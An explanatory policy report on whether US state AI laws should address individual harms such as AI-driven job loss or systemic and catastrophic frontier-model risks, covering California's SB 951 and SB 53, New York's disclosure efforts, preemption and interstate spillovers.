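# What state AI policy should cover: individual harms such as job loss, or systemic and national-security risks

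## What does a state decide when it sets the scope of its AI policy?

State AI policy is the laws and rules US states use to govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people and organisations use it. States have written most of the American law made specifically for AI. Congress has passed only narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Other federations also have to divide this work between national and regional governments, but the dispute over how to divide it has gone furthest in the United States.

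Two California laws show the range of what a state can take on. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, changes the notice that an employer must send before a mass layoff. Employers with a workplace of 75 or more people already had to give staff and officials 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more workers there. The National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, an employer whose layoff results wholly or substantially from AI or other automation must also state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which tasks the technology will take over, and what kind of technology it is. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), does not forbid such layoffs or lengthen the notice period.

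SB 53 applies to the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Steptoe, *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2025). The largest of these companies must write, follow and publish a safety plan. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by the legislative tracking firm MultiState.

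SB 951 deals with individual harm, meaning a loss to an identifiable person, such as a dismissal, an unfair refusal, a fraud or an injury. SB 53 deals with systemic risk, meaning a danger to many people at once, or to institutions and markets, that no single victim's complaint would reveal or remedy. It specifically covers catastrophic risk, which frontier AI statutes define as a foreseeable danger of mass casualties or very large damage, though each sets its own threshold. Some of these dangers are also national-security risks because they threaten the country's defence or critical systems. The usual example is help with building a biological weapon. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

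A state can pass laws on both individual harms and systemic or national-security risks, as California has. The choice between them still matters because legislators have limited time, enforcement agencies have limited staff, and several federal proposals would let states regulate one but not the other.

### Whom a law binds, and when

Once a state has chosen which harm to address, it must also decide who has to act on it. The developer builds and trains a model. The deployer uses it, for example in customer service or to sort job applications. An employer is a deployer when it uses the system on its own workforce, and states often write separate rules for that case because labour law already governs the relationship. The user is whoever types the prompt or spreads the result, and most laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) bind users. One legislative session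 can cover all of these. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bills awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September 2026 applied to employers, advertisers, large online platforms, healthcare providers, AI developers, chatbot providers and attorneys.

A state also decides when to intervene. It can act before a model is trained. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. A state can also act when a model is released. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025). The governor later signed an amended act.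 A state can also regulate a system in use. From July 2027, a California employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a human corroborate the decision (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Or a state can wait until after the harm and make it easier to sue. Since January 2026, defendants in California have not been able to argue that the AI caused the injury autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

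Model-level regulation covers how developers build and release models, use-level regulation covers particular uses, and conduct-level regulation covers behaviour such as fraud, whatever the tool. Model-level rules correspond only loosely to catastrophic risk, and use-level rules only loosely to individual harm. States can use similar instruments to address different harms. For example, one of California's 2026 chatbot laws requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to child users and submit to independent audits, while Illinois requires audits of frontier developers to address catastrophic risk.

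### The legal terms

A state's authority to regulate AI comes from its police power, the general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within its borders. California's layoff-notice law and restaurant hygiene codes are based on the same power. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, the law professor Rubenstein argues that AI regulation falls comfortably within it in most areas of concern.

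Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it takes three forms.

- Express preemption occurs when Congress writes the displacement into a statute. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models.
- Conflict preemption occurs when a state law clashes with a federal one. If a federal law forbade developers to publish a security flaw and a state law required them to publish it, the state law would yield.
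- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so complete that courts infer no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a state's registration offence for foreign nationals on that ground.

A federal floor lets stricter state laws stand, while a federal ceiling displaces them. The federal WARN Act, which requires notice of mass layoffs, is a floor. It covers employers with 100 or more workers, and California can cover workplaces with 75. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, would set a ceiling by barring states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade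 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A generally applicable law covers conduct regardless of the technology used. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under one such type of law, their consumer protection statutes. Federal bills often protect generally applicable laws with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft Great American AI Act would have kept state rules on the use of AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

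### Three questions that people often run together

A state setting the scope of its AI policy has to consider which harms matter most, which level of government is able to deal with them, and which level has the legal authority to do so. Arguments about state AI policy easily shift from one of these questions to another, but answering one does not answer the others.

How people rank harms depends on their values and on the evidence. Those who give great weight to a small chance of mass death will rank engineered pandemics above biased hiring software, but people who give more weight to documented harms may well reverse the order.

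A state's ability to address a risk depends on its expertise, enforcement budget, and access to classified information, and on spillover, meaning the good and bad effects of one state's rule on people in other states. California's employment department can readily handle a layoff in Fresno, but it is much harder for a state to contain a model that anyone in the world can download. According to the Boston 25 News report, the governors acknowledge that Congress and federal agencies have farther-reaching means of dealing with AI threats.

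Whether a government has the legal power to regulate depends on the Constitution and on what Congress has enacted. Federal law can preempt state law, but as Rubenstein points out, the absence of federal law cannot. Nothing in the Constitution requires regulation to be efficient. So a state may be entitled to regulate a danger it is poorly equipped to handle, and the federal government may leave its own power unused.

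The Trump administration and supporters of California's SB 1047 may differ over how grave the dangers of frontier AI are, but they openly disagree about which government should respond to them. The bill's supporters warned that AI could spread weapons of mass destruction and dangerous cyber capabilities, and concluded that California should act if Congress would not. The administration has taken some frontier dangers seriously enough to restrict or delay the release of cutting-edge models on national-security grounds, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), yet it opposes state regulation of those same models. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 would let states keep their police powers over matters such as fraud and child protection but would bar them from regulating AI development, according to Sheppard's *The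 Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

### How much the states are doing

The number of state AI bills still appears to be rising. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in the 2026 sessions. The nonpartisan National Conference of State Legislatures had counted over 800 in 44 states and the District of Columbia by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, has the best recent figures for enacted laws. He counts 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. The 2026 count excludes everything that California's governor signed in September.

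The number of state AI bills in 2025 depends on what counts as an AI bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted. MultiState counted 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, up from 634 and 99 the year before. Its definition includes bills on study committees, self-driving cars and facial recognition. In both counts, about 12 percent of the bills became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference's narrower count, of bills aimed at the private sector, rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

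Only a small part of this activity concerns catastrophic risk. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted the 2025 bills tracked by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. High-risk decisions about people accounted for 11.7 percent, employment for 9.6 percent and chatbots for 3.8 percent. AI safety accounted for 5.4 percent and frontier models for 2.9 percent, or at most 8.3 percent together. The share is smaller still among enacted laws. Of the 144 that MultiState counted, 67 restricted deepfakes, 28 placed duties on private companies, and two, California's and New York's, set safety rules for frontier developers. Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026. By July, states had passed 14 laws on companion chatbots that year.

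These shares measure legislators' attention better than they measure the laws' effects. SB 53 binds only a few companies, but people in every state use their models. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier bills of this type. Engine reports that OpenAI called the pattern "reverse federalism", meaning that rules from a few big states become the national standard in practice.

Texas lawmakers had filed over 30 AI bills by 20 November for a session that opens in January 2027, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections and will also hold both houses of Congress from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may still move faster than Congress.

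### Timeline

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the first US bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order that directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
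- 30 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 951.
- December 2026: The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House. Trahan is rewriting it to preempt only weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

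## Can individual harms be separated from systemic risks?

Individual harms are much harder to separate from systemic risks across the full range of AI harms than in the clear cases of layoffs, which SB 951 addresses, and catastrophic risk, which SB 53 addresses. Researchers classify some harms by who suffers and others by what went wrong, and the resulting categories do not match.

### Three ways to classify AI harms

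In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) sorts harms by whose interests they damage. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, and collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest that everyone shares. Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system, which can cause all three at once. A person of colour whom the system misidentifies suffers an individual harm, and all the people it treats this way suffer a collective harm. The system also causes societal harm because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

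Smuha is mainly concerned that European law leaves most enforcement to individuals, who often have little chance of success. Many never learn that an AI system treated them badly, or cannot prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Others know, but have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Some have consented to the practice in return for a service, even though it also affects people who did not consent. Societal harm is even harder to attribute to anyone, because it tends to appear late and to build up from the actions of many organisations.

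Environmental law faced similar difficulties, and Smuha borrows three remedies from it. EU law requires an impact assessment before a project that could seriously damage the environment, a public agency monitors the state of the environment, and members of the public can challenge certain decisions without showing personal harm. None of these depends on a victim coming forward. A US state could adopt versions of the first two for AI under its police power.

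Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort risks by cause. Misuse occurs when someone uses AI unethically, for example to run a phishing campaign. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, where a technology changes people's incentives in a way that leads to harm, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. Their example is Europe's railways in 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although the trains ran as planned. They also count labour displacement as structural, because AI would cause it by making it steadily more attractive to replace workers with capital.

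They argue that people who study a harm tend to look only at the last step before it happened. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering can prevent this kind of accident, but so can liability rules or regulation that change what the company gains from taking the risk.

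The Uber crash also shows a weakness in the scheme, because it was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with misuse and accidents for this reason. It adds that one could reserve the term for risks with especially important structural causes, but that this category would have vague boundaries.

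The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, sorts risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and notes that the EU's AI Act gives the term a different meaning. The two systemic risks it lists are labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy, which include the effects of companion chatbots. It places cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

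The Safety Report's definition nearly reverses the usual framing of the dispute over state AI laws, in which job loss is an individual harm and weapons and cyberattacks are systemic risks. Under the report's definition, a state that left systemic risks to the federal government would give up responsibility for regulating AI's effects on jobs and companion chatbots but keep responsibility for bioweapons. Anyone who proposes to divide responsibility between individual harms and systemic risks therefore has to say which definition they mean.

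### Job loss fits both descriptions

If a call centre dismisses a worker and gives the calls to an AI system, the harm is clearly individual because the worker, the employer and the date can all be identified. If call centres across the country instead keep their existing staff but stop recruiting beginners, nobody loses a job, but there are fewer jobs for people starting out, and no one can name the people who would have been hired.

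The evidence partly supports the second picture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that, since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen for early-career workers but held steady or grown for older workers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions customer service agents among the exposed occupations, so the same line of work could produce both kinds of harm.

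A state's usual tools detect only dismissals. California's new layoff notices will count jobs cut because of AI, but employers do not have to send one when they leave vacancies unfilled. The state could look for a decline in hiring in its employment statistics, but those would not show which employers had cut back or whether AI was the reason. Researchers have the same difficulty. Data on which occupations actually use AI are scarce, so most studies rely on estimates of how much of a job AI could affect.

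It is also unclear whether lawful job loss counts as a harm. Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests, and in most circumstances a US employer may lawfully replace staff with software. On that definition, a whole occupation could disappear without anyone being harmed. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* finds a similar gap in EU rules, which focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Legislators can still decide to address these effects, but they cannot simply ban the applications that threaten jobs, because those applications often also raise productivity.

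No fixed number of layoffs turns individual harm into systemic risk. A thousand layoffs may barely affect a large city's economy, while the same number in a small town could close shops and cut the tax revenue that pays for its schools.

### Four questions to ask about any harm

Since the labels settle so little, it is more useful to ask four questions about each harm.

- **Who suffers it?** The answer shows how much of the harm falls on the state's own residents, and whether anyone can identify them.
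- **Where does it originate?** It may begin with a developer's training choices, an employer's decision or a criminal abroad.
- **Where can someone stop it?** This is often a different place. A state cannot arrest a hacker in another country, but it can require a utility to secure its systems.
- **Can a victim prove it?** If so, lawsuits and complaints can do much of the work. If not, a public body has to go looking for the harm.

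The table applies these questions to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Who suffers it? | Where does it originate? | Where can someone stop it? | Can a victim prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre layoff | The dismissed staff and, if there are many, their town | The employer, possibly at a head office in another state | At the workplace, where the state can require notice or support for staff | The dismissal, yes; AI's part in it, usually only if the employer discloses it |
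| Rejected job applicant | The applicant, and others like them if the tool is biased | The employer's screening process and the software vendor's design | At the employer or the vendor | Rarely alone, because the applicant sees only the refusal |
| Teenager harmed by a chatbot | The teenager and their family | The company's design and training choices | Mainly at the company, partly through age checks and parental controls | Often the injury and the conversations; the causal link is harder |
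| AI-assisted attack on a water utility | The utility's customers | The attacker, possibly abroad, with help from a model | At the developer, through safeguards, or at the utility, through its defences | The damage, yes; who did it and which model helped, often not |
| Decline in entry-level hiring | People who would otherwise have found work, most of them unidentifiable | Separate decisions by many employers | Nowhere in particular; training and tax policy may soften it | No |

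The rejected applicant is the clearest individual victim in the table, but has some of the weakest evidence. Nobody can tell from one rejection whether the software is biased. Someone has to compare how it scored many applicants, and only the employer or the vendor has those records. Finding this individual harm therefore takes an audit or a monitoring agency.

The water utility presents the opposite problem. An attack on it is a national-security risk if a foreign government is responsible, but the people who lose their water all live in one place, and the state can regulate the utility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. The state may have little influence over the model used in an attack, since developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, after releasing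 them. Even a state that left national security entirely to Washington would still have to decide how well to protect its water systems.

The classifications clash most over companion chatbots. The Safety Report discusses them under systemic risks, but a family that sues over an injury to a child is bringing an individual claim. The family may have a record of every conversation, but the company can still dispute that the chatbot caused the injury, because research on how these products affect users is at an early stage and its results are mixed. A change in the product's design could protect children in every state, even if only one state had forced the company to make it.

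Individual harms can be separated from systemic ones by who suffers them, but this distinction is a poor guide to which legal instrument will work. It also does not show which level of government should use that instrument, which depends largely on how far the effects of a state's rule extend beyond its borders.

### What happens when effects cross state lines

The Center for the Study of Federalism illustrates spillovers with acid rain, which falls in eastern states because of pollution from coal-burning power stations in the Midwest. A state government that answers only to its own voters has little reason to consider effects on other states, so it tends to do too little of what benefits them and too much of what harms them.

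In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates showed that local governments will provide too little of a public good when outsiders share the benefits but the governments count only local benefits and costs (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024, *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*). The standard remedy is a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the cost and pays more when outsiders receive more of the benefit.

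States can regulate too much when people in other states bear some of the costs. Manufacturers usually sell one product nationwide, and Issacharoff and Sharkey (2006), in *Backdoor Federalization*, argue that they tend to design it for the largest states or the one with the strictest liability rules. Buyers everywhere then pay for a standard most of them had no part in choosing. Issacharoff and Sharkey note that Justice Louis Brandeis, who described states as laboratories of democracy, wanted their experiments to be "without risk to the rest of the country".

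An invented example shows the size of both effects. A state with 10 percent of the national population is considering three AI policies. The first would fund a laboratory that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which would make the whole country safer. The second would order vendors to rebuild their hiring software to fit a peculiarity of the state's labour law, which would help only its residents. The third would impose a safety rule on developers that protects everyone, and the developers would pass the cost on to customers nationwide. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

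| Invented rule | National benefit | National cost | Net for the country | State's benefit | State's cost | Net for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 1,000 | 300 | +700 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Rebuilt hiring software | 200 | 1,000 | −800 | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| Developer safety rule | 1,000 | 300 | +700 | 100 | 30 | +70 |

The state would pay the laboratory's full cost but get only 10 percent of the benefit, so it turns down a project that would leave the country $700 million better off. It adopts the rule on hiring software because 90 percent of the cost falls on outsiders, even though the rule leaves the country $800 million worse off.

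For the developer safety rule, the two distortions cancel out. The state receives 10 percent of the benefit and bears 10 percent of the cost, so it gains whenever the country does. In general, if *B* and *C* are the national benefit and cost, and *b* and *c* are the state's shares of each, a self-interested state adopts a rule when *bB* > *cC*, or *B/C* > *c/b*. The country gains when *B/C* > 1. The ratio *c/b* is 1 for the safety rule, 10 for the laboratory and 0.1 for the hiring software. The national benefit must therefore be more than ten times the national cost before the state will act on the laboratory, but only more than a tenth of the cost before it will act on the hiring software.

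An assessment of a state's AI rule should therefore count both how it harms and how it protects people in other states. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, argues that AI companies cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules delay products or make them unavailable elsewhere. But if the rule prevents a nationwide disaster, it also protects people in those other states. Frazier also objects that they never had a vote on the rule, and weighing its harms against its benefits does not answer that objection. Someone in Ohio might prefer to get new models sooner and accept more risk, but cannot vote out a California legislator.

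### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the rules work, that legislators care only about their own residents, that no other government acts, and that nationwide benefits and costs are spread evenly across the population. California is close in size to the invented state, with 12 percent of the country's population and 14 percent of its economic output, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. But several of the largest AI developers are based there. If a safety rule cut their profits or payrolls, California would bear more than its share of the cost, which would push it towards regulating too little. A state with no AI industry would bear less than its share and might regulate too much. Issacharoff and Sharkey describe both tendencies in product liability, where states may treat an industry leniently if it could leave and impose heavy liability on companies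 based elsewhere.

The assumption that companies sell the same product everywhere is most realistic for rules that change how they train a model. A company can tailor a notice, an age check or a human review to one state much more easily. For this reason, Frazier would have states protect people at the point of use and leave the development of frontier models to the federal government. But a state's rules on use can also affect products in other states. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions had forced nationwide companies to re-engineer their products. And some rules on developers, such as SB 53's duty to publish a safety plan, cost the company money but do not require it to train a different model.

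A rule that imposes costs elsewhere is not necessarily bad. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that such costs are often justified and that courts should weigh them against the benefits. In some economic models, neighbouring governments also reach an efficient result without central intervention, for instance by voluntarily paying each other, though Agrawal and colleagues regard these as exceptions.

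Agrawal and colleagues also describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local control does better than central control unless spillovers are strong enough to outweigh the advantage of letting each community choose what suits it. On that reasoning, the layoff notice is a good candidate for state law, and a rule that changes how companies train frontier models is a good candidate for federal law. But the model compares local action with central action, and Congress has so far passed only narrow AI laws. If the invented state dropped its developer safety rule because Congress was better placed to adopt one, and Congress then did nothing, the country would be $700 million worse off.

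## What can a state do about jobs lost to AI?

Most of the tools states already have for job loss apply only when an employer dismisses someone. States can therefore do more about jobs lost to AI if employers are mainly dismissing workers than if they are mainly hiring fewer of them.

### Dismissals or missing hires?

The largest recent estimate comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. It found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause. Comparing employment with a past trend cannot show that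 AI is responsible, because the gap reflects everything that has changed since the pandemic, including the end of the technology industry's hiring boom.

Young workers seem to have fared worst. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment was 19 percent lower for workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI than for their peers. This gap could come from dismissals, slower hiring or both.

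Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about a seventh of the white-collar shortfall, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21 percent of all cuts, in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). In a June 2026 Gallup poll, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Gallup noted that this may understate AI's indirect effect, since AI can make possible a restructuring that the employer describes in other terms.

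*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide rise in unemployment claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026.

These results are compatible because someone who was never hired cannot claim benefits for losing a job, so a slowdown in hiring could leave claims flat while employment fell below its trend. If the Burning Glass report is right about hiring, a law that responds only to layoffs will miss most of the jobs lost to AI.

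### Layoff notices

California's new layoff-notice law, SB 951, began as a much stronger bill. When Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced it in February 2026, it required 90 days' notice if automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*. The April version also required a separate notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for work that AI had taken over, according to National Law Review.

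| | Early version (to April 2026) | Signed law (30 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days, as before |
| Trigger | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees within 30 days, at a workplace of 75 or more; also closures and long-distance relocations |
| When hiring stops | Separate notice giving the number of posts, the occupations and the AI tool | No notice; the state must report on hiring by 1 January 2028 |
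| What the layoff notice says about AI | The system, its vendor, the tasks, the reason for adopting it and any retraining on offer | Number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks, and the type of system |
| Job protection | At employers with over 100 workers, no discharge without good cause during the notice period, and a right of first bid on other openings | None |
| Contractors | Included after six months | Not included |

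The 25 percent test would have covered small employers. A company of 40 people would have had to give notice before replacing ten of them, but the signed law does not apply to companies that small.

Legislators narrowed the bill in several steps. By mid-May they had cut the notice period to 60 days and dropped the percentage test but kept the hiring notice, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). A later version raised the threshold to 50 workers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill then became an amendment to the state's existing layoff-notice act. Near the end, legislators removed the hiring notice and its penalty of up to $500 a day, as the successive versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site show. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 56 votes to 15.

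Instead of requiring the hiring notice, the law requires the state's Employment Development Department to study the subject. The law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of recruitment for an occupation or position, caused at least partly by AI or other automation, even if people still work in that job. The department's report may recommend a notice for such cases, but it needs to cover only "one or more" of four listed topics, according to the text on GovBuddy. One of the four is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without collecting any new information from employers.

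Workers who receive a notice mainly gain time and a way to get help. Since January 2026, California employers have had to state whether they will arrange services through the local workforce board, such as a session on finding work and training. An employer that chooses to arrange these services must do so within 30 days, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

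The information about AI is less reliable, because the employer decides whether AI was a "substantial part" of the cause and the law does not define the phrase. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the penalties have not changed, so SB 951 adds no fine for an employer that leaves AI out. An employer can also stay under the threshold by dismissing 49 people in March and another 49 six weeks later, in which case it owes no mass-layoff notice under the California act for either group.

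New York has tried the same approach for longer. In March 2025 its Department of Labor added a checkbox to the state's layoff-notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The department confirmed to Bloomberg Law that Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among them (*AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses*, 2026). In December 2026, Giella also reported no notice citing AI.

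Either AI has caused no mass layoffs in New York or employers are not reporting them. The form makes it easy not to report them. New York added the question without amending the statute, so some employers may think an answer is optional. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, by the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025), describes the checkbox as mandatory. Employers may also be unsure whether AI has to be the only cause of a layoff or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

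Some companies are more forthcoming with their investors. Oracle said in its June 2026 annual filing that its use of AI had led to job reductions, in a year when its workforce fell by about 21,000. The chief executive of the payments company Block credited AI in a shareholder letter for a staff cut from about 10,000 to under 6,000. These statements are not necessarily more accurate than the New York forms, since a company may want investors to think it is ahead on AI and may not want its staff to read that software is replacing them. But they make it hard to treat the empty boxes on the New York forms as good evidence that AI has eliminated no jobs.

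California's law avoids one of New York's problems by putting the duty to disclose in the statute. According to Giella, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also requires layoff notices to address whether AI or another technological change caused the cuts. California's first notices under the new rules will show whether a statutory duty changes what employers write.

### Annual reports by employers

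A state can require businesses to report each year on jobs that disappear without anyone being dismissed. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring such reports, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would apply to any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees, and to every publicly traded company there regardless of size, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026).

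By 1 March each year, these businesses would have to estimate how many employees they had displaced because of AI and how many had lost hours. They would also count the people they had hired, or given more hours, because of it, and report the "previously filled positions" they chose not to refill because of AI (Mondaq, 2026). The rest of the report would cover why and how often the business uses AI, who oversees it, and how it handles sensitive personal data. The Department of Labor would publish only totals by sector, region and size of business, not individual employers' reports.

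A business that missed the deadline could face a fine of up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. If it corrected the violation within 90 days of receiving notice, the state could reduce or waive the fine. On the Senate floor, Senator Borrello called the bill "very onerous" and asked how anyone could know that AI had affected a hiring decision, according to The Post-Journal (2026).

Borrello's question raises a serious problem for the bill. Suppose a marketing team of ten starts using AI and produces more work, and its manager does not replace two people who leave. The manager may not know whether AI led to that decision or whether a weak sales year would have led to it anyway. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools raise productivity instead of directly replacing people, and that the bill's failure to distinguish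 the two would make the data inconsistent. Frazier made a similar objection and suggested that New York work with AI companies to get more timely information on how businesses use their products.

The Act would require the department to write standard forms, which could reduce the inconsistency if the instructions were precise. Even if the totals are unreliable, the estimates may still help to spot changes, as long as each employer counts the same way every year. The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, argues that legislators need this kind of data before they can decide what to do next.

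Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of December 2026 to sign or veto the Act, and appears to have done neither by the start of that month. In August, the sponsors and several unions publicly urged her to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required chatbots and similar products to warn users about inaccurate answers, because she found it inflexible and constitutionally doubtful (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)). That veto is weak evidence of how she will treat a reporting duty for employers. She could also sign the Act in return for amendments, such as a later date for the first reports, which would otherwise be due on 1 March 2027.

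### Tracking unemployment claims

California's AI-Unemployment Tracker uses data the state already collects, the previous occupation that people choose from a list when they claim unemployment benefits. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan institute at the University of California, built the tracker with the state's employment department and update it monthly. They do not ask employers why they laid workers off.

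Hyman and colleagues give each occupation two scores for exposure to AI. One estimates the share of its tasks that a large language model could help someone complete in half the usual time or less. The other measures how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. The researchers then sort claims into three groups. Occupations that score 0.49 or more on the first measure are in the high-exposure group, which includes customer service representatives and software developers. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low-exposure group.

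If AI were causing many layoffs, claims from the high-exposure group should rise faster than claims from the other two. Statewide, claims from all three groups have moved roughly in parallel. High-exposure occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023–2025, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase.

Claims did rise among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, and they stayed high through May 2026, while claims from workers with low exposure showed no such change. Claims from highly exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were especially high in technology sectors. Hyman and colleagues do not attribute these increases to AI alone, because technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. To check whether their method could detect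 AI layoffs, they looked at the major layoff announcements most plausibly linked to AI and found clear spikes in claims from highly exposed workers afterward.

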